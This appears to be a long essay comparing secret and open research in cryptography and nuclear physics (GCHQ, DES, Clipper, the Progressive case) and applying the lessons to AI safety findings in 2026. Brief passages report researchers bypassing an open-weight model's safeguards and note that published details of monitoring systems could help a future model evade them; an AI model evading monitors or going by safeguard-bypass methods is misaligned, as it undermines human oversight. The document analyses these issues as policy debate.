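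Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea of public-key encryption in June 1976 and the key exchange that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman circulated their encryption method, now called RSA after their initials, in April 1977. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea and a little over three years ahead on the first working method. Williamson wrote up his version of the key exchange in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, but Ellis recalled that Williamson had thought of it much earlier, so GCHQ's lead there is harder to measure.

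GCHQ kept silent until December 1997, when it released Ellis's history. Ellis had died a few days earlier, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). Diffie accepted that the British had made the same discovery in parallel, Times Higher Education reported in *Going to war over prime numbers*. Ellis's original papers came out only in March 2016 (Baker 2016, *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, a cryptography mailing list post with the links).

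GCHQ made little use of its lead. The arithmetic was slow on 1970s computers, and an enemy who controlled the line could replace the recipient's number with one of their own and read whatever the sender encrypted with it. In an internal paper of December 1977, Ellis wrote that many people feared this kind of "spoofing" might make the method unusable.

The open researchers had already proposed a remedy. According to an official US profile, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman introduced digital signatures as well as public-key cryptography. A digital signature is a number that can prove who sent a message, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it but anyone can check it. Ellis's history doesn't describe an equivalent at GCHQ.

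GCHQ's customers probably also had less need for the invention. Armed forces already had couriers and a chain of command to deliver keys, while a shop and its online customers have neither. Open researchers could find uses that GCHQ had little reason to look for.

### Differential cryptanalysis and the DES tables

The longest lead with firm start and end dates was in a method of breaking codes. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages that cash machines send to a central computer. IBM's design became a US standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, gave IBM technical advice. The government published the full design but not the reasons behind it.

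DES encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and runs 16 rounds of scrambling. Each round combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight substitution tables and uses the output to alter the other half. Each table replaces six bits with four. The tables matter most for security because every other step is linear, and an attacker could undo linear steps with simple algebra.

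DES combines message and key with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who does not know the key cannot follow a message through the rounds. But differential cryptanalysis uses two messages at once and follows the *difference* between them. Both messages meet the same key bits, which cancel out:

(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters a table without knowing the key. The output difference is uncertain, but some values are more likely than others. For the first DES table, when the input difference is 110100, only 8 of the 16 output differences can occur, and one of them occurs for 8 of the 32 input pairs. By chaining likely differences together, the attacker can predict a pattern across many rounds. They then obtain encryptions of a huge number of message pairs and look for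 a pair whose outputs fit the prediction, because such a pair reveals bits of the key.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out this attack publicly from 1988 and published their papers on DES from 1990. Don Coppersmith, who had been a member of IBM's team, then revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known the method by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it.

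One of the team's rules allowed at most 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference to produce the same output difference. The attacker's chance of predicting any one table's output difference is therefore at most 1 in 4. Other rules spread differences across tables, so the attacker usually has to predict many tables. For example, if two inputs to a table differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the wiring between rounds sends those bits to different tables.

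The attacker's best remaining option is a pattern that involves three neighbouring tables in every second round and none in between. The designers arranged the tables to make this pattern as unlikely as they could. Its chance of surviving a round with three active tables is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234.

Biham and Shamir found a shortcut that leaves only 12 rounds to predict, six of them with active tables. If the rounds are treated as independent, the chance of the whole pattern is (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion. They estimated that the attack would need roughly 160 trillion messages. The attack was impractical because the attacker would have to get the target's machine to encrypt all of them.

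IBM kept the method secret after talks with the NSA because it worked against many other ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the US lead over other countries. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, as he acknowledged, but the tables are public and anyone can check that they follow the rules. Hellman and colleagues worked out several of the rules from the tables in 1976, about 14 years before the public learned what the rules were for.

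Secrecy did harm in two ways. Many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in DES, and IBM could not answer them without revealing the attack. The suspicion was wrong about DES's tables, though a later NSA-backed standard, Dual_EC, gave better grounds for it. Designers elsewhere also received no warning, so IBM's knowledge protected users of DES but not users of other ciphers. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and Bert den Boer broke a four-round version in 1988 by comparing the encryptions of related messages.

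### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric, published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that IBM's rules only partly protected against. It uses simple relationships between a cipher's input and output bits that hold noticeably more or less than half the time. An attacker can combine small biases in several tables to infer key bits from enough encrypted text.

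IBM's team had required that no single output bit of a table be close to a linear function of the input bits. As far as Coppersmith remembered, they did not apply the same test to combinations of output bits. Matsui built his attack on a bias in the fifth DES table, where one of the input bits equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, rather than the 32 expected by chance.

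His attack needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker does not have to choose the text. Coppersmith did not consider the attack a practical threat because collecting enough text was still so hard, but he recommended that future ciphers use the stronger rule. The team that was some 16 years ahead on one attack had therefore left the cipher open to a closely related one, which an outsider found. The NSA may have known about linear cryptanalysis and not told IBM, in which case it let a weaker rule into a national standard.

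### The SHA repair and the Flame malware

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software uses fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a file, so it should be impractical to find a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint. In 1993 the US standards agency NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm, or SHA, which the NSA had designed. In 1995 NIST replaced it with a version containing one small change. The government said the change fixed a weakness but did not describe the weakness.

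Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a likely explanation in 1998. SHA first expands a file into a longer series of 32-bit words. In the original version, changing a bit in one word could affect only the bits in the same position in later words. This made it fairly easy to plan changes that cancelled one another out. Chabaud and Joux showed how to find a collision in about 2⁶¹ steps, when a good hash function of that size should require 2⁸⁰. The 1995 version shifts the bits by one place during the expansion, so changes spread to other positions and the attack fails. The NSA has not confirmed that this was the flaw it had found, but it probably was, because the repair closely matches the attack.

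In 2012, security researchers found another secret method in Flame, malware that had spied on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had used a collision in MD5, an older hash function, to forge a certificate so that Windows would accept the malware as a genuine Microsoft update. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens examined the certificate and showed that the attackers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack.

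The Flame attackers were less far ahead than this might suggest. Stevens and his colleagues had published a general method for such collisions in 2007, and in 2008 they and others used it to forge a certificate. The attackers built their own version of this public attack, and Windows was vulnerable because Microsoft had not fully stopped using MD5.

### The lags in years

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Secret lead |
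|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (GCHQ) | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 (GCHQ) | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Between 1974 and August 1976 (GCHQ) | November 1976 | 3 months to almost 3 years |
| Digital signatures | No known secret discovery | 1976 | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 (IBM and NSA) | 1990 | About 16 years |
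| Linear cryptanalysis | IBM's rules covered it only partly; NSA's knowledge unknown | 1993 | None known |
| Weakness in the first SHA | By 1995 (NSA) | 1998 | At least 3 years |
| Flame's MD5 collision variant | By 2010 (Flame's makers) | 2012 | At least 2 years |

The later leads look shorter, but this is weak evidence that open research was catching up. The table can include only discoveries that somebody has since published, leaked or admitted. If an agency discovered something in 1995 and is still 30 years ahead, that discovery is missing from the table. The typical secret lead may therefore be longer than these examples suggest.

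The public learned of these ideas because open researchers rediscovered them, well before any official release. GCHQ disclosed its work about 20 years after others had repeated it, and Coppersmith's paper came four years after the first public descriptions of differential cryptanalysis. Open researchers published their findings even though the US government sometimes tried to limit what they could publish.

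### A new secret lead in 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

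Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The companies say the new findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not named the weakened systems, but Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was among them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks and a report that British officials saw no immediate threat.

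This resembles IBM's position in 1974, when the company found a powerful attack and withheld it after talking to the NSA. But this time the public knows there is something to find. Ellis wrote that nobody had looked for public-key encryption while it seemed impossible, so the announcement alone may shorten the lead. Other people will also have increasingly capable AI models to search with.

On 30 November, Anthropic released four related papers on lattice-based encryption, which two of the post-quantum standards use. One describes a faster attack for quantum computers that is still far from practical, and the other three support the security of such systems, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A new group of 21 cryptographers wants AI companies to share failed attacks too, including which systems held up and how much computing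 power each attempt used, according to *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报. Without that information, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a system survived a serious attack or only a weak one.

### Whether AI safety knowledge can spread the same way

Biham and Shamir could rediscover IBM's attack because they had the complete DES design, which the government had printed in its official journal. Chabaud and Joux had the SHA standard, and Stevens had a copy of the forged certificate. They also needed mathematical skill and modest computing power. Every copy of DES used the same tables, so a flaw Matsui found in Japan was in every American bank's copy.

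AI researchers need much more: a model's weights, enormous computing power to train a comparable one, and records of how it fails in a particular job. Findings about one model may also not apply to another. Cao and colleagues' results varied even between copies fine-tuned in the same way.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly make up for this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a general capability index with those of closed models, whose weights are private. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached it 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

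Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

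These gaps are much shorter than IBM's 16-year lead, but they compare only products that people can buy or download. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

More importantly, the indexes measure what a model can do, while a safety researcher wants to know how it fails and how to prevent that. Open-weight developers have caught up much faster on capability than on safety. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or potentially dangerous biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor,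 but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

A university team can still use a capable open-weight model for safety research, such as studying how fine-tuning weakens refusals or looking for hidden faults that appear only in certain contexts. If a company or agency has secretly found a general weakness in how developers train language models, outsiders have a fair chance of finding it too, much as Biham and Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis.

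Researchers cannot rediscover what happened on a classified network. Studying Kimi would not show them how often a model in Maven misidentifies a target, or how often officers notice the error. That information becomes public only if someone releases or leaks it, so the time GCHQ took to disclose its work is a closer comparison than the time others took to repeat it. If the Pentagon kept its 2026 error records secret for as long as GCHQ kept Ellis's proof secret, researchers would first read them in 2053.

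## Attempts to restrict what public researchers publish

Anyone can study an open-weight AI model and publish the results. In nuclear physics and cryptography, officials and sometimes the scientists themselves tried to restrict publication to keep open research from foreign rivals. Most of these attempts failed within months, but one in 1940 may have set back the German atomic programme.

### The physicists' pact of 1939

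In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

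Early in 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. Fermi agreed to delay the Columbia group's papers only after Szilard and another physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted him.

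At the end of March, Szilard's circle sent a proposal to Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which was doing similar experiments. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

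Joliot-Curie refused within about a week. He believed in open science, and he feared that his team would lose the money to develop nuclear power if another group published first. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which seemed to be the idea of two refugees with little influence. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French team's main discovery, so it no longer seemed to be a secret.

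On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

### Breit's committee and the silence in the journals

Szilard went on persuading colleagues one at a time. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the measurement, but a senior colleague asked him to, and he did. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it.

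Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This case is the strongest evidence that scientific self-censorship has ever worked, but it worked only because the Germans measured carbon incorrectly. Otherwise, secrecy would have gained the Allies less than a year.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published research that was a step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection to weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already organising a system for reviewing papers on fission before publication. He asked journal editors to send them to a committee of physicists, which would release the harmless ones and circulate the others to a limited number of researchers. The committee promised to publish those later with their original dates, so their authors would not lose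 credit. (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April, but Weart puts it around the start of June.)

Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals published about fission, without any law or government involvement. The war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

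But the silence was easy to notice. During the war, TIME reported on the "voluntary censorship" and on the leading American physics journal's drop from two issues a month to one. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgii Flerov saw that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one.

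Flerov's letter may have made little difference to Stalin's decision to order a small atomic project in September 1942. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb project, pointed out in a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books that a spy had also given Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.

Soviet physicists had learned from open publications too. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that two of them used a paper Peierls published in 1940 to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium, rather than tons. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it.

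### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

Congress replaced voluntary limits on publication with legal ones in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which in its present form covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists until an official declassifies it, whereas information ordinarily becomes secret only when an official classifies it. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers argued that this applied even to a private writer's original work.

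Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for a small magazine, *The Progressive*, in 1979. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls finding important clues in two encyclopedia articles by physicists who had helped to design the bomb. Their drawings correctly showed one of the three ideas that the government later called the secret, and he worked out the other two in a few months.

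The government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March 1979. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He also weighed the risk of wrongly silencing the magazine, which could be corrected later, against the risk of a nuclear war, which could not be undone. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

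On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that revealed the same principles. The Justice Department gave up trying to suppress the H-bomb articles the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* (1979). The Progressive's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, confirms that the government gave the letter's publication as its reason.

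The government's lawyers may also have feared losing on appeal. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By dropping the case, the government kept the law intact, and no higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally use the born-secret rule to silence someone who never had access to secrets.

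The injunction delayed Morland's article by about six months. Morland later noted that, more than two decades after he published, the same five countries were still the only ones with acknowledged hydrogen bombs. But that is weak evidence that his article was harmless, because building a hydrogen bomb also requires scarce materials and a large industry. North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017, and the public cannot tell whether published designs helped.

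### The cryptography disputes, 1977 to 1999

Cryptographers faced a different law. The United States regulated encryption as a munition, and exporting technical data about it without a licence could be a crime. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that its publications and conferences might break this law. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own.

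Martin Hellman of Stanford University was about to present new cryptographic work with his students at a conference. Stanford's lawyers thought the students would be harder to defend than a professor if prosecuted, so Hellman gave their talks himself while they stood beside him. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring licences for private researchers' cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

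Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can also order an applicant to keep an invention secret, even if no public money paid for it. In April 1978 it sent such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. He could have faced two years in prison for disclosing his work. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

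The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks with the universities, and a study group proposed in 1981 that cryptographers send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes, but authors would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, and that restrictions would leave businesses and ordinary people with weaker protection for their data.

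Some authors did send in papers, but the system worked only if everyone who received a copy kept it private. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

The longest fight was over computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department treated the program as a munition, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

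The appeals court withdrew its decision in Bernstein's favor so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules for published source code in January 2000, before those judges had ruled. As in the Progressive case, the government backed down without a final ruling on its powers.

### The rule for fundamental research

During the same years, officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that open scientific communication was only a minor source of the leaks. President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985.

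The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. The term means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development and production. Reagan's policy was that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted".

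If national security requires controlling research, the agency paying for it has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. This keeps officials from funding open research and then demanding silence about work they never classified. In a later memo, the Defense Department told its contracting officials to follow this rule. The Association of American Universities posted the memo as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

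The directive makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and the export laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticized this loophole soon after the directive was issued. The university association COGR (2001) nevertheless read the directive as excluding university research from export controls, which is a broader exclusion than the text supports. University research is protected mainly by the export regulations themselves, which exempt published information and fundamental research.

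### Why one attempt worked

| Attempt | Was the field small? | Was the hazard credible? | Was it voluntary? | Could rivals rediscover the result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's pact, 1939 | Yes | Leading physicists doubted it | Yes | Yes, within weeks | Collapsed when Paris refused |
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Yes | Yes, and Europe was at war | Yes | Yes, but Germany misjudged carbon | Controlled American papers on fission |
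| Davida's secrecy order, 1978 | Small but growing | The government never showed it publicly | No | Yes | Withdrawn in about two months |
| Progressive injunction, 1979 | No, amateurs could join in | Experts disagreed | No | Yes, from public sources | Delayed one article by about six months |
| NSA paper review, 1981 | Growing | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Some authors took part; the field kept publishing |
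| Licences for encryption code, to 2000 | No | Yes, encryption can hide enemy messages | No | Yes, foreign programmers wrote their own | Relaxed after court defeats |

Rivals could rediscover the results in every case, so that possibility alone does not explain why Breit succeeded. His attempt differed from Szilard's mainly in timing and method. Physicists took the danger more seriously once the Germans were overrunning France, and Breit could work through a few journal editors instead of asking every laboratory to trust the others.

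The size of the field matters because one defector can reveal a secret. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 99% chance of keeping it. The chance that 20 people all keep it is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For 500 people, it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a method that worked for American fission research in 1940 would be hard to use in AI, where thousands of people publish and many post their papers online without waiting for a journal.

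### Which laws could reach alignment research

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. They can therefore classify a study of Claude on a Secret network, but not a professor's privately funded experiment on a downloaded copy of Llama. They can also classify the work that a developer does for the Pentagon, but not the research that it does on its own account. Directive 189 gives the developer's own research little protection, however, because it covers neither proprietary nor privately funded work.

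Restricted Data is the main exception, because information can fall into this category no matter who owns it. A researcher who tests a chatbot by asking how to design a nuclear weapon might create Restricted Data if the chatbot answers correctly. Courts have not settled whether the law covers machine-written text. This risk is one reason to do such tests with the government, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile.

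The Invention Secrecy Act could apply to a new way of controlling or monitoring AI models, but only if its inventor applied for a patent. Most alignment researchers publish their work instead. Export controls could affect them more when they share unpublished technology or model weights with foreign colleagues. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models and did not restrict papers, and the next administration announced in May that it would rescind it. The law is also unsettled on whether weights, which nobody can read as they would read source code, count as speech as Bernstein's program did.

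As of December 2026, there was no publicly known case of the government using any of these powers to block an alignment paper. This is only moderate evidence that it has not happened, since people under a secrecy order cannot freely discuss it. The Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic restricted the company's business but not its publications.

The government has more influence over voluntary decisions not to publish, and over its own work. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, has halted its public reports. When OpenAI and Anthropic consulted officials about their cryptography findings, the process was closer to the review that the NSA proposed in 1981 than to the injunction against The Progressive, but a few companies are much easier to persuade than a whole field of academics.

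### Whether researchers should withhold safety findings

Publishing some safety findings can do harm. A paper that shows how to remove a model's safeguards could help criminals as well as the developers who need to repair those safeguards. A detailed account of what a monitoring system checks for could help an attacker, or a future model trained on the paper, evade the system. Published test questions can end up in training data, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen the answers.

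The carbon measurement suggests that hiding one result can matter even if rivals could obtain it themselves. Judge Warren's comparison of mistakes also favours caution, because only a decision to withhold a paper can be reversed later. Even a delay of a few weeks may give developers enough time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

The case against withholding is that the people who most need a safety finding may never receive it. If one of the eight suppliers to the Pentagon's classified networks finds a flaw and tells only the government, the other seven may keep selling models that have it. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis similarly left other designers' ciphers vulnerable to that attack. Secret findings are also more likely to be wrong, because fewer people can check them. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on general capability, so a rival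 may soon find the same flaw.

Secrecy would also hurt researchers' careers. In 1939, Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet established their reputations. Alignment researchers who could not publish would have the same problem, and some would probably move to subjects where they could.

It is harder to tell whether a country gains when its rivals' AI is unsafe. Learning to make models follow instructions reliably may give a rival better weapons, but without that knowledge it may deploy a model that misidentifies an American ship or gives its commanders a false warning of attack. While withholding a bomb design makes a rival less likely to get the bomb, withholding a safety method may leave it with the same weapon and less control over it. In that case Judge Warren's argument favours publication, because withholding the method might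 lead to the irreversible mistake.

The arguments for secrecy are therefore strongest for details that mainly help an attacker, such as working methods for defeating safeguards and the questions in a test that is still in use. They are much weaker for general methods of making models reliable, or for the news that a type of flaw exists. Researchers who hold back details could follow Breit's scheme in letting scientists decide which papers to delay and promising to publish them later under their original dates. They would also need to set a deadline for publication, which Breit never did.

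## Secret agencies as judges of systems the public relies on

The US government had little success in stopping outsiders from publishing, but it could still influence which technology the public used. Since the 1970s the NSA has helped design or approve encryption for banks, phone companies and ordinary computer users. In June 2026 President Trump gave the agency's director a similar role in AI, deciding which new models are so good at hacking that the government wants to see them before release.

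The NSA knows attacks that nobody has published, which helps it judge public standards. It also has two jobs, protecting American communications and reading foreign ones, and a weakness in a public standard can help it read foreign communications. People who cannot see the agency's reasons have to guess which job its advice was meant to serve.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt phone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and they persuaded AT&T to install a new NSA-designed chip, called Clipper, instead. In return the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that he and other civilian cryptographers first read about the plan in The New York Times in April 1993.

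Clipper was supposed to give the public stronger encryption than DES while letting police with legal permission listen to calls. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. For every call, the two phones set up a temporary session key to scramble the conversation. The sending chip then transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the encrypted 80-bit session key and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. The whole block was encrypted with a secret key common to all the chips.

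Police who recorded a call could open the block, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their halves of that chip's permanent key. With the full key, they could recover the session key and decrypt the call. The receiving chip was designed not to decrypt anything until it had a valid block, to stop people from leaving the block out.

The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was secret. To reassure the public, the government offered security clearances to 11 outside experts, who could study the cipher and publish their opinion of it but not its details. Five accepted. Not all of them were very independent, since one worked for AT&T and another for Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory.

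The five first met on 21 June 1993 and published their findings on 28 July. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, a search for weak keys and a check for vulnerability to differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM had once kept secret. The reviewers acknowledged that they did not have time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, so they concentrated on reviewing how the agency had designed and tested Skipjack.

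The panel found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack. Its keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, so an attacker trying every key would have to test 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of searching Skipjack's keys to fall to the cost of searching DES's keys in 1993. The panel also concluded that the cipher would stay strong even if its design became public. The government wanted to keep the design secret because publishing it would have revealed NSA techniques and allowed people to build compatible devices without police access.

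The panel was right about the cipher, though perhaps only narrowly. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government gave up on Clipper. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of the 32 rounds of scrambling, but it did not work on the full cipher.

### The checksum flaw

Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. After he and a colleague, Steve Bellovin, wrote a neutral online summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited him to its headquarters. The NSA gave him a card containing a close relative of the Clipper chip and agreed that he could publish his findings. Tamper-resistant hardware kept him from examining Skipjack, so he studied how the chip forced people to send the LEAF.

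A receiving chip does not have the sender's serial number or permanent key, so it cannot verify that the block contains the session key (Blaze 1994, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*). It can check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random block has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing.

A cheat could use their own chip to test random blocks until one passed. Each test took Blaze's card about 0.038 seconds, so the average search lasted

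65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds to forge a block. An ordinary chip at the other end would accept it, but police would find only random numbers in place of the session key. The sender's messages would stay private, and the forgery would harm only the government.

NIST (1994) replied that Clipper had still met its "basic design objective" of secure communication with access for lawful wiretaps. This was a fair defence of the telephone version, since few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection, but a poor one of the cards, which the government intended for uses such as email and stored files, where delay matters much less. Blaze had also found ways for two cooperating users to avoid, without any search, sending the block at all.

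The designers could easily have prevented the forgery. With a 32-bit checksum, the average search on one card would have taken about five years. The block had no room for the longer checksum, but Blaze suggested leaving out 16 bits of the session key, which police could have recovered by trial and error in a few seconds.

The panel had been better placed than Blaze to notice this flaw, because NSA staff had briefed its members on the LEAF. But the president had asked them to assess the algorithm. They knew that security depended on the whole system, and they promised a later report on the rest because parts of it were unfinished. Forging a LEAF does not require breaking Skipjack, so the flaw did not contradict their report. Nor did anyone need secret knowledge to suspect the flaw. Ken Shirriff had raised the possibility in an online discussion group in January 1994, months before Blaze's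 paper.

A reader in 1993 could easily have mistaken the approval of Skipjack for approval of Clipper. The flaw in Clipper damaged the NSA's own plan, so the agency would presumably have been glad to know about it before manufacturing began.

### Dual_EC, a standard with room for a back door

A later NSA design put the public at risk instead. Encryption software makes keys from random numbers, which usually come from a generator. This is a program that keeps a secret number called its state, calculates an output from it and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output and the keys made from those outputs. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, including Dual_EC, which came from the NSA.

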